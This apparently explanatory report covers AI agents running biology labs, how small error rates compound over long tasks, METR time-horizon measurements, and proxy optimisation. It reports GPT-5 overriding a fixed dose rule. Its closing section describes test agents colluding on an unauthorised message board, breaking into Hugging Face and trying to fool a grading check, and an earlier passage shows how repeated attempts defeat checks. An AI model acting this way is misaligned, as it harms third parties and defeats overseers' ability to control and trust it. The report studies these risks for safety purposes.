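At AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, agents also write the instructions that people wrote at Ginkgo. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular operations*, a paper its developers published in *Nature* in November 2026, describes the system. A user asks for an experiment in ordinary language, and a planning agent divides the work among other agents that search the literature, manage the chemicals, design the procedure, write code for the instruments and control them. VnExpress' *Tác nhân AI tự vận hành phòng thí nghiệm sinh học* (2026) reports that the system uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was far from the newest model by the time the paper appeared.

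AutoDNA has more than 20 kinds of instrument, each with its own controls. The system uses their manuals to turn each instrument's functions into a short list of services in plain language, such as "transfer" and "mix" for a pipette. The agents then test their code in a simulation that tracks liquids and container positions. In one case, described in 网易科技's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), the simulation caught code that would have measured a sample before it was in the instrument.

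In the longest demonstration, the agents stored a sentence in DNA and read it back. They converted the text into DNA's four-letter code, had the machines make 78 strands, sequenced them and recovered the text exactly. This took 11,382 hardware operations over about 203.5 hours, or eight and a half days. The number of operations shows that the system can run for a long time, but not how hard the work was. The exact recovery is better evidence of what the agents can do, because the result could be checked against the original text, whereas most research has no known answer to check against.

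The agents also improved a method of making DNA with enzymes. They could choose which conditions to vary, such as the chemicals, their concentrations and the reaction time, without people defining all the options first. The average yield for each added letter reached 97.8%, about the same as human experts have reported in published work. In another demonstration, AutoDNA found a cancer-related mutation in a patient's sample.

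People had less to do during these experiments than in the Ginkgo project, but they still did some of the work. During the DNA storage run they removed waste and replaced liquids and tubes, and VnExpress reports that they also added 108 pipette tips. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) notes that people had built and configured the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, helped after some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules. Work with living cells would be harder to automate because cells grow and change during an experiment.

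Someone who refills pipette tips during an experiment might neither approve the next step nor know what the experiment is for. Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist quoted by Turner, questioned whether AutoDNA had enough human oversight, since its users could start an experiment and then lose track of it. Haibo Chen, one of its developers, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated safety plan, with steps that require human authorisation and a way to monitor and pause experiments.

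AutoDNA may also be hard to copy elsewhere. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, pointed out in a commentary that instruments from different manufacturers use different software interfaces. Without a common standard, he argued, each autonomous laboratory could become a separate engineering project.

### Checking commands against a live model of the bench

Whether a command is safe can depend on what has already happened. For example, an instruction to draw liquid from a well is wrong if an earlier step has emptied the well. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's VERID system, which deals with this by keeping a live digital model of the laboratory bench. The model tracks the position of each container, the liquid in each well and the number of clean pipette tips.

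An agent sends VERID its commands in blocks, each covering one stage of an experiment. VERID copies its live model and runs the block on the copy. If the simulated robot hits something, overfills a well, draws air or runs out of tips, VERID rejects the block and the agent can correct it. If the block passes, the real robot carries it out and VERID updates the live model. VERID also stores the commands, measurements and video together, so that people or agents can trace a later problem to a particular movement.

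The researchers tested VERID with food colouring and water, which are cheap and easy to measure. In one test, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The row of tips was 72.0 millimetres long and the trough only 71.2, so the simulation rejected the command. The agent switched to seven tips for mixing and took its samples in two groups of four.

VERID's simulation cannot catch effects that its model leaves out. In another test, an agent had to dilute dyes by half at each step, but each step diluted most of them by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. The agent suspected poor mixing. A person watched the video and found that the tips were too close to the bottom of the wells, where dense dye collected and the plastic partly blocked the tips. The simulation had allowed the faulty commands because they were physically possible. With the tips 1.5 millimetres higher and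 a better mixing routine, each step diluted the dye by a factor of 1.92 to 1.99.

An agent made a similar diagnosis with less help in the experiment with seven tips. The eighth tip seemed to deliver too little dye, because its readings were 28 to 47% lower than the others. Repeating the original experiment would have produced the same misleading result, but the agent designed a test in which a different tip stayed dry during mixing, and the low reading moved to that tip. The other seven tips had been carrying extra dye on their inner walls, and the eighth had been working correctly.

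The researchers also had agents work without human supervision to identify the dyes in unknown mixtures and the amount of each, using a camera and a limited number of wells and tips. One agent had notes from an earlier agent and could run more than one experiment. Its prediction error was 58, where zero is perfect, compared with 307 for the earlier agent. Another agent also had notes but had to plan everything in advance, and its error was 162, slightly worse than its predecessor's 142. These were only a few trials with different mixtures, but they suggest that notes helped most when the agent could also react to its own results.

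Google has also used agents to design molecules that bind to proteins. The results of one screen misled the system until it added controls. 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, reports that Google still regards the work as a research prototype and that people review the molecular sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robots.

### From a written plan to a working experiment

A protocol that a biologist can follow may be too vague for a robot. "Mix gently", for example, has to become a volume, a speed and a number of repetitions. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BioLab bench, which measures how well AI systems make this conversion. The benchmark has 294 tasks based on 98 established protocols in molecular and synthetic biology.

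The benchmark scores the written procedures for qualities such as completeness and sensible quantities. It then checks that the code is valid Python, that its quantities match the procedure, and that the robot maker's software accepts it. The software rejects code if containers clash or volumes fall outside the machine's limits.

The researchers also built ProtoPilot, a multi-agent system whose code passed all three checks in 96.6% of tasks. Code from LabScript-AI, another specialised system, passed in 64.6%, and code from the best general-purpose model passed in 35.0%. The general-purpose models scored 77 to 86 out of 100 on a separate measure of code quality, so code can score well on quality and still contain a fault that stops the robot from running it.

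The comparison needs some caution because the same team made both the benchmark and the winning system. The robot in the main test comes from MGI Tech, whose chief AI officer, Meng Yang, is one of the paper's corresponding authors. But ProtoPilot kept most of its advantage on other machines, with pass rates of 85.3 to 91.2% across four robot platforms, compared with 8.8 to 55.9% for LabScript-AI. Three bench scientists who did not know which system had written each procedure also ranked ProtoPilot's first in about 71% of cases. Newer models have since overtaken the general-purpose models in the test, so the 35.0% may no longer hold for the best ones.

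General-purpose models can also do much better when software checks their work. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) connected Claude models to a laboratory control system that returned a list of errors whenever a protocol broke its rules. The agent corrected the errors and tried again until the protocol passed. In 63 of 65 trials (97%), the resulting protocol needed no human correction. These trials involved mixing colours in a simulated laboratory, which is much simpler than most tasks in BioLab bench. The agent also needed a person's approval for any action that changed something.

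Jiang and colleagues tried ProtoPilot's procedures in a laboratory, because a procedure can pass a software check and still fail as an experiment. In routine tests, bacteria grew in all 96 wells where growth was expected and in none of the blank wells. The researchers then asked for 16 altered versions of two light-producing proteins, and DNA sequencing confirmed the altered genes for 15 of them. People had first answered ProtoPilot's questions about the goals and the available materials and equipment.

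A longer DNA construction task failed at first. Bacteria grew on a control plate that should have stayed empty and covered the other plates too thickly to use. ProtoPilot attributed the failure to weakened antibiotic and too much liquid on the plates. It changed both, and the next attempt worked. This shows that an agent can recover from a failed experiment, but not which of the two causes mattered. The failure was also easy to see, and a milder one could have gone unnoticed without the control plate.

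### Supplies and repairs

Robots that work through the night still need people on call, as Sisson (2026) describes in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*. A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, makes new materials. A jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty container can stop the whole process. The system then alerts a graduate student, who checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely.

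A-Lab works with powders and ovens, so its failures may differ from those in biology, but laboratories that handle liquids have similar interruptions. AutoDNA needed human help after some equipment failures. In Google's dye tests, a communication fault stopped one run, and an instrument error interrupted another after the robot had prepared the samples. VERID's stored model let the agents resume where they had stopped without preparing everything again, which saves materials and time. Software still cannot fix physical problems such as a jammed rack or a spill.

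Published accounts tend to describe individual breakdowns without totalling the hours people spend on them, so it is hard to tell how much labour these laboratories save overall. A laboratory can automate much of its pipetting and still employ a sizeable staff, as Ginkgo did with its six remote monitors and the people who loaded its machines.

### Why biology lags behind cyber operations

Agents work much faster on a computer network than in a laboratory. A plate in the Ginkgo project usually had to incubate for 20 hours before the robots could measure the result, and sometimes for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than 20 hours for the whole Zero Energy cyber range. Robots can partly make up for the slower pace by testing many mixtures at once, but GPT-5 still had only six rounds in six months. It could compare thousands of results within a round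 but had few chances to learn from them and try a better idea.

A failed biological experiment uses up chemicals, plates and machine time, whereas an agent on a cyber range can repeat a failed command almost for free, and its developers can reset the range by copying files. Smith and colleagues found that materials, not staff, accounted for most of the cost of experiments in an automated laboratory. This cost gives laboratories a reason to check designs in software first, and is why Google's researchers practised with food colouring before moving to more expensive biological materials.

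Much laboratory skill is tacit, learned through practice and seldom written down. An experienced technician may know that a liquid forms crystals when cold or that a pipette tip should not touch the bottom of a well. An agent can read the manual and still lack this knowledge. Far more of what an agent needs for cyber operations is already text, including source code, error messages and documentation. VERID's records, which link each movement to its result, could help supply the missing laboratory knowledge, but someone has to collect such records for many kinds of experiment.

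Results in biology are also harder to verify than results in cybersecurity. An agent that has taken control of a computer can show it by running a command that only an administrator may run. A biological measurement is often a proxy for what the researchers want. The $422 mixture made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates GPT-5 had used for its search, probably because the tubes let in more oxygen. A ranking of mixtures from one kind of container may therefore be wrong for another. Computer predictions are even less reliable. Delley and colleagues report that 60% to more than 80% of the top-ranked designs for target-binding proteins typically fail in the laboratory.

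Outside experts may also disagree about what a result means. A-Lab's researchers announced in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials within days, but working out what the robots had made took people much longer. Other scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction, as Sisson reports.

These limits keep the number of consequential actions, N, lower in biology than in cyber operations, but they do not make each action safer. People have time to check the work while they wait for a result, but the only sign of a faulty experiment may be a slightly different number. Physical delays will shrink more slowly than software delays, since a faster model does not make a reaction finish sooner.

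### The steps by degree of automation

The table lists the steps from most to least automated in the published projects. Many laboratories still do most of this work by hand.

| Step | Degree of automation | What agents and robots do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next experiments | High within a set goal | Designed the mixtures on 480 plates at Ginkgo and chose which conditions to vary at AutoDNA | Set the goal, the budget and the available materials |
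| Handling liquids and measuring | High for routine formats | Dispense ingredients, time reactions and take readings | Load materials and run unusual formats by hand |
| Checking commands before they run | High for known errors | Reject impossible movements, volumes and positions | Write the rules and add missing ones |
| Writing the robots' instructions | Partial to high | Wrote working code at AutoDNA and in ProtoPilot's tests | Wrote all the protocols at Ginkgo |
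| Analysing results | Partial to high | Find patterns and revise the next round | Interpret unclear or surprising results |
| Diagnosing failed experiments | Partial | Suggest causes and design tests to find them | Inspect samples and video, and correct wrong explanations |
| Confirming important results | Low to partial | Run controls and repeat measurements | Decide what counts as proof and retest by other methods |
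| Preparing biological materials | Low | Point out problems and suggest ingredients | Make cell extracts, DNA and chemical stocks |
| Restocking and repairing machines | Low | Send alerts and resume interrupted runs | Refill supplies, clear jams and replace parts |
| Choosing the research aim | Low | Suggest ideas within a project | Decide what to study and whether to allow it |

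## How small error rates add up over long tasks and many runs

Two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed for Ginkgo's robots had basic flaws. Smith and colleagues describe how, on one plate, the model tried to override the fixed dose of a base solution of buffer and salts to make room for more of the other ingredients. The wells then held more than the 20 microlitres the experiment allowed. On the other plate, GPT-5's code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. Only glucose and ribose from its recipes reached the wells, and the wells made no protein.

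The wrong divisor was plainly an error. The override is harder to classify, because GPT-5 broke a rule that limited what it could add. People found both flaws only after the robots had run the plates. At this scale, the loss was probably little more than some materials and machine time.

### The error rate before and after a filter

Two plates in 480 is an error rate of 0.42%, but that is the rate after validation software had checked every design and rejected some. This rate corresponds roughly to p × (1 − c) in the formula for expected harm, so the failure rate p must have been higher.

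Agents with very different error rates could produce the same 0.42%. Suppose one agent wrote 505 designs and the software filter rejected 25 flawed ones. Counting the two that slipped through, 5% of the designs had flaws, and the filter caught 93% of the flawed ones. Suppose another agent wrote 600 designs, the filter rejected 120 flawed ones, and two again slipped through. Then 20% of the designs had flaws, and the filter caught 98% of the flawed ones. Without the filter, the first agent would spoil about one plate in 19, and the second about one in five.

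At the rate after the filter, 48,000 plates would include 200 flawed ones. That estimate is based on only two cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 24 to 720. The number also depends on how people respond to each flaw they find. Smith and colleagues added a rule to the validation software after the override, which should prevent that flaw from recurring. A laboratory that added a rule after every flaw would probably see fewer than 200 flawed plates, unless a fault in shared code spoiled many at once.

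The number of failures rises in proportion to the number of plates, since a flaw on one plate doesn't affect the others. In security, even a proportional rise can be serious. If an agent installs a patch on 10,000 laptops, with a 0.1% chance of failing on each, about 10 laptops will stay unpatched, and an intruder may need only one. The chance that the agent patches every laptop is about 1 in 22,000.

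### Chains of steps

The same arithmetic applies to a long task in which every step has to work. If each step fails with probability p, the first step succeeds with probability 1 − p, the first two with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and so on. The chance of completing n steps is

**success = (1 − p)^n**

If every step has the same 0.1% chance of failure, failures are independent, and one failure spoils the task, an agent completes a 1,000-step task 37% of the time. AutoDNA's longest demonstration involved roughly 11,000 hardware operations, and an agent with that error rate would complete that many steps about once in 60,000 attempts. AutoDNA did finish, so either its error rate was far below 0.1% or most of its errors did no lasting harm.

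Agents can repair some of their errors. If an agent repairs a share r of them, the formula becomes

**success = (1 − p × (1 − r))^n**

If the agent still makes errors on 0.1% of steps and repairs 99% of them, one step in 100,000 does lasting damage, and the 11,000-step chain succeeds about 90% of the time. If the agent repairs only 90% of its errors, the chain succeeds 33% of the time.

| Unrepaired errors per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 11,000 steps |
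|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically never |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.002% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 33% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising the share of repaired errors from 90% to 99% therefore helps as much as cutting the error rate tenfold. Developers can do either. Google's VERID, for example, raises the share of repaired errors by catching impossible robot commands in simulation.

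But an agent can repair only the errors it notices. If 5% of its errors are undetectable, r cannot exceed 95%, even if the agent repairs every error it notices. At an error rate of 0.1%, the 11,000-step chain would then succeed at most 58% of the time.

### Splitting the work and voting

Another way to make a long task more reliable is to split it into small steps, give each step to several agents and take the majority answer. Suppose each agent gets 1% of the steps wrong. A single agent would almost never complete 1,000 steps without an error. With three agents, a vote can go wrong only if at least two of them fail on the same step. If their errors are independent, that happens on about 0.03% of steps, and the whole task succeeds 74% of the time. With five agents it succeeds 99% of the time, but uses five times as much computation as a single agent.

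Voting does not help when the agents make the same mistake. If all five get the same 0.1% of steps wrong, the success rate falls back to about 37%, and adding more voters does not raise it. Copies of one model are likely to share some mistakes because they were trained the same way.

The steps also have to be small and separate enough for software to compare the answers, as when calculating the volume for one well. An intrusion investigation usually can't be divided this way, because each discovery changes what the investigator should look for next.

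### Time horizons as a measure of reliability

It is hard to count the steps in a task such as repairing a program, but time horizons avoid this problem by using human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. An agent then gets six independent attempts at each task. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time:

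**success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/H)^b)**

Here, t is the human time for the task, H is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, H was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can safely work unattended. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. METR also chooses tasks that people cannot easily split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas finding a series of faults in a complex system can count as one long task.

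A 50% success rate is far too low for changing the settings of a live network. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Readers therefore have to extrapolate from the 50% or 80% horizon to estimate how long a task an agent can complete with 99% reliability.

### The constant-hazard model

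Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to do this. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. This is the formula for a chain of steps again, with minutes in place of steps. The chance of success halves each time the task grows by one 50% horizon:

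**success = 2^(−t/H)**

An agent with a horizon of two hours would complete a four-hour task 25% of the time and a six-hour task 12.5% of the time. To find the 99% horizon, set success to 0.99 and solve for t:

**t = H × ln(0.99) ÷ ln(0.5) ≈ H ÷ 69**

So the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5 that would be two minutes.

The model also predicts the 80% horizon, which METR does measure. It predicts 44 minutes for GPT-5, but *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, reports that METR's estimate was 25 minutes. GPT-5 was therefore less reliable on short tasks than a constant risk of failure would imply.

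Later analysis found the same pattern in other models. Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which adds a number k that lets the risk change as the task goes on:

**success = 2^(−(t/H)^k)**

If k is 1, the risk stays constant, and if k is below 1, it declines as the task goes on. Hamilton found values significantly below 1 for every model, clustered around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Because of these results, Ord abandoned the constant-hazard model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). With k at 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for GPT-5 is 21 minutes, much closer to METR's 25 minutes than the constant-hazard model's prediction.

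The table applies these values of k to an agent and a human with the same 50% horizon.

| Length of task | Constant risk (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | Human (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than the original model predicted and worse on short ones. Under the Weibull, the 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon, or about seven seconds for GPT-5. But METR's curve fits the data slightly better and, according to Ord, gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. The data don't show which is right, and Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". A 99% figure derived from a 50% horizon is too unreliable to use when deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised.

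The measured risk could decline even if an agent does not become more careful as it works, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Some short tasks are hard, which lowers the success rate on short tasks, and some long tasks are easy, which raises it on long ones. This flattens the curve as a declining risk would. METR's results for GPT-5 support this explanation. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

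Repeated attempts and voting could help with the tasks that had mixed results, but would do little for the ones that GPT-5 failed every time. For those, someone has to change the model or its tools, or give the work to a person.

The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rose steadily outside that range. Moving an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A fixed chance of failure per minute cannot explain why difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes.

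### Current horizons and their limits

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests had few very long tasks and the human completion times for those were more often guesses. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

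METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models still fell short of people on work that required judgement and had no answer that software could check.

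The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in these times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) found that correcting one mistake in its statistical model cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

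Everyday work may be much harder for agents than the tests suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with data from work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam used horizons extrapolated from other benchmark scores, so the gap does not directly measure error in METR's tests. But METR also expects agents to perform worse on ordinary work, which is less tidy than its tasks and often cannot be checked automatically.

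### Whether reliability keeps up with capability

Research seems to conflict on whether agents' reliability is improving as fast as their capability. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy had improved much more than reliability, but METR finds very similar trends in the 50% and 80% time horizons and expects the same at higher success rates. In Hamilton's analysis, k also changed little between model generations, which would make all the horizons grow in proportion.

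Much of the conflict comes from different uses of the word "reliability". METR measures how often an agent succeeds, so a more capable agent is more reliable at any given task length. Rabanser and colleagues measure qualities such as consistency from run to run, which can stay poor while the average improves. Zhu and Cai cite a similar result from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, where an agent did much worse when it had to succeed in every repeated trial of a task. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

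Even by METR's measure, failures on a given task fall more slowly than the horizon grows. With k at 0.6, doubling the horizon reduces the failure rate on a short task by about a third, and halving it takes a horizon about 3.2 times as long. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the failure rate on such tasks halves about every six months. This extrapolates from older models, but it gives a rough idea of how quickly people can add work without causing more failures.

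### Silent failures

These formulas assume that somebody eventually finds out whether a task succeeded. A silent failure raises no alarm and produces output that looks plausible but is wrong. GPT-5's unit bug was easy to notice because the wells made no protein. A bug that left out a fifth of one ingredient would have produced normal-looking numbers.

Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, studied silent failures in liquid-handling robots using the Opentrons OT-2, a relatively cheap model common in university laboratories. Some robots that cost $100,000 or more use pressure sensors to check whether a pipette has drawn up and released its liquid. The OT-2 has no such sensors and keeps running if a pipette draws in air. The AEGIS system adds a check of the robot's instructions before a run and uses a camera to monitor the pipette during it.

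The first check looks for instructions that the robot can carry out but that would ruin the experiment. For example, a DNA test usually includes a control sample with no DNA, to reveal contamination. If the code tells the robot to use the same pipette tip for a DNA sample and then the control, the robot can contaminate the control. AEGIS gives a language model 22 rules about such mistakes and has it check the code against them.

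The researchers tested this on 24 sets of instructions, 13 of which contained a planted error. All five language models they tried caught all 13. The models raised one to three false alarms with the rules, compared with three to eight without them. Two of the supposedly correct sets, taken from the robot maker's tutorials, reused tips in a way that could cause contamination. The test covers only errors that the rules describe, so it does not show how well AEGIS would find unfamiliar ones.

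Physical failures were harder to catch. In recorded tests with a large pipette, the camera system detected 23 of 36 planted failures, or 64%. It also raised false alarms on 6 of 10 normal wells. Its success depended on how large the fault was:

| Failure | Caught |
|---|---|
| Pipette released only 25% of the liquid | 3 of 3 |
| Pipette released only 50% | 2 of 3 |
| Pipette released only 75% | 1 of 3 |
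| Pipette released nothing | 5 of 6 |
| Air bubble in the tip | 1 of 6 |

The numbers are small, but the check seems to work worst on the failures that produce the most believable readings. An agent may accept the slightly low result from a well with three quarters of its liquid, but it would probably notice an empty well even without the check.

In live tests, AEGIS also sent images of suspicious wells to a language model, which decided whether to pause the robot. The system detected a missing tip in all five trials. It caught incomplete releases of red and yellow dye in three of five trials each, but caught none of five with water, because a clear liquid in a clear tip is almost invisible to the camera. When the model examined every well, the system caught all five incomplete releases of each dye, but still only one of five with water. Examining every well would raise the estimated cost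 per plate from $1.63 to $10.33.

A failure can also go unnoticed when every robot works properly. The materials laboratory A-Lab reported making 41 of the 58 compounds it attempted. Setty and colleagues cite this 71% success rate as a reminder that an experiment can fail even when the run is completed. But the more troubling cases were among the 41 reported successes, which other scientists disputed before the journal published its correction.

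The dispute was over how A-Lab had identified the substances in its powders from its measurements, so a camera watching the robot could not have caught the problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) concludes that success in such a laboratory depends on reliably identifying what it has made. If the agent uses the same identification software to judge whether the experiment worked, one error can mislead both the agent and the people who read its report.

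### How one bad reading spreads

A silent failure does more damage when later work builds on it. Suppose an agent trying to improve a detergent enzyme tests 1,000 versions, whose true stain-removal scores lie between 40 and 60. A robot accidentally puts a double dose of enzyme into five wells, which doubles their scores to between 80 and 120.

Only 0.5% of the readings are wrong, but they are the five highest. If the agent bases the next round on the top five versions, every one was chosen because of a bad reading. Even if the robot measures the next 1,000 versions perfectly, they all descend from ordinary enzymes. When the scores fall back below 60, the agent may attribute the drop to its latest changes and abandon some that were useful.

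Choosing the best results also selects for errors that make a result look good. Retesting the winners is an effective defence, because a random double dose is unlikely to happen to the same mixture twice. Smith and colleagues tested four copies of every mixture on each plate and retested promising mixtures in other containers. Copies offer less protection against a fault that affects them all. GPT-5's unit bug affected every well on its plate, so all four copies gave the same wrong result.

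Errors that make a result look bad are harder to find this way. If the robot gives the best enzyme half the intended dose, the enzyme's score drops to 30 or less and the agent discards it. Nobody retests it, because laboratories usually retest only winners. The project loses its best candidate, and its records show an ordinary failure. To catch such errors, a laboratory also has to retest a random sample of rejected versions, which uses materials on mostly poor enzymes.

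In cyber operations, if an agent wrongly records a server as patched, later agents may leave it out of their searches for weaknesses, making each search less likely to find the fault. Checking the server directly instead of relying on the record would keep the error from affecting later searches.

### When failures grow faster than the work

Failures grow in proportion to the number of separate tasks of the same kind that people run, but making each task longer increases losses faster than it increases the work. As long as failures are rare, a task with twice as many steps is about twice as likely to fail, and each failure wastes twice as much work, so the expected loss per task roughly quadruples.

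For example, an agent with a 0.1% error rate per step might perform 11,000 steps as 1,100 tasks of 10 steps each. About 11 tasks would fail, and 1% of the work would be lost. If it performed the same number of steps as 11 tasks of 1,000 steps each, about seven would fail, and 63% of the work would be lost. Counting only failed tasks would therefore make the long tasks look better. Checking and saving the work every 10 steps would reduce the loss to about 1%, provided the check found every error.

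Failures also grow faster than the amount of work when later rounds build on earlier errors, since a single bad reading can send thousands of accurate experiments in the wrong direction. They grow more slowly than the work when people fix the cause of each failure they find, as Smith and colleagues did after the override, or when agents improve while their tasks stay the same. If the failure rate halves every six months, a company can double its number of short tasks in that time without an increase in failures. If it also lengthens the tasks as fast as the agents' horizons grow, the share that fail will stay about the same, and each failure will spoil more work.

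## When an agent pursues the wrong target

The errors in the previous section were random. A robot that accidentally doubles a dose is as likely to do it to a poor enzyme as to a good one, and the number of such errors grows roughly in proportion to the amount of work. Errors from misaligned optimisation grow differently, because the agent searches for whatever scores well. If the score is flawed, a longer search is more likely to find the flaw.

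### What selection does to a score

A proxy score combines the thing people want with some error:

**proxy = true value + error**

Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 versions of a detergent enzyme. Their true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of one point, and so do the random measurement errors. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 points. The best score is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 4.6 points. Since true value and error vary equally, the top-scoring version is only about 2.3 points better than an average version, and measurement error accounts for the other 2.3 points.

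| Versions tested | Winner's apparent gain | Real gain | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 points | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 points | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 points | 3.4 | 3.4 |

A larger search still helps the laboratory, but it makes the winner's score more misleading. Averaging four independent readings of each version reduces the problem by cutting the variance of the error to a quarter, so that 80% of the winner's measured gain is real.

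Taking more readings does not correct an error that recurs in every reading. Suppose one version in 1,000 bleaches the dye in the test stain without removing the stain, which adds 10 points to its score every time. A search of 10 versions has a 1% chance of including such a version, a search of 1,000 has a 63% chance, and a search of 5,000 has a 99% chance. A bleaching version almost always wins when one is present. The laboratory would therefore do 500 times as much testing to search 5,000 versions as to search 10, but would on average get a worse enzyme, only about 0.8 points better than an ordinary version instead of 1.1.

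An ordinary fault that affects one version in 1,000 spoils one result in 1,000, but in this example selection picks out the equally rare flawed version, and the laboratory acts on it. The example also assumes that the versions vary at random, but an agent can study how the scoring works and aim for the flaw.

### Repeated attempts against a check

The identity for expected harm assumes that failing and catching are independent, which is false when an agent keeps trying. Suppose a check stops 99% of bad attempts. An agent that makes a single bad attempt by mistake has a 1% chance of getting through. If an agent makes 300 attempts and each has an independent 1% chance, the probability that at least one gets through is

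**1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%**

The check is the same, but the catch rate has fallen from 99% to 5%. Even 69 attempts give the agent an even chance.

Real attempts are rarely independent. A check with consistent rules will block the same attempt all 300 times, but an agent that learns from each refusal may get through in far fewer than 300 tries. Several agents can also divide the attempts among themselves and, if they can communicate, share whatever works.

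Repeated attempts also help staff, because each blocked attempt is a warning they can act on. If staff respond to one in ten of these warnings by shutting the agent down, its chance of ever getting through falls from 95% to about 9%. If they shut it down after the first warning, the chance is 1%.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what the agents were trying to achieve. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning.

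OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days, and left off many of the safeguards its public products have. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

Many of the tasks may have had no valid solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30 to 40% of the target programs, the specified weakness cannot give an agent what it needs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that some model had solved.

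An agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help on an internal service the agents shared. Other agents answered, and the service became an unauthorised message board. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

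The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. They could have submitted those answers and received full marks, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the answers. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the specified weakness. They spent days trying to learn how this supposed check worked and how to fool it. According to METR, this was also the main reason they attacked Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs.

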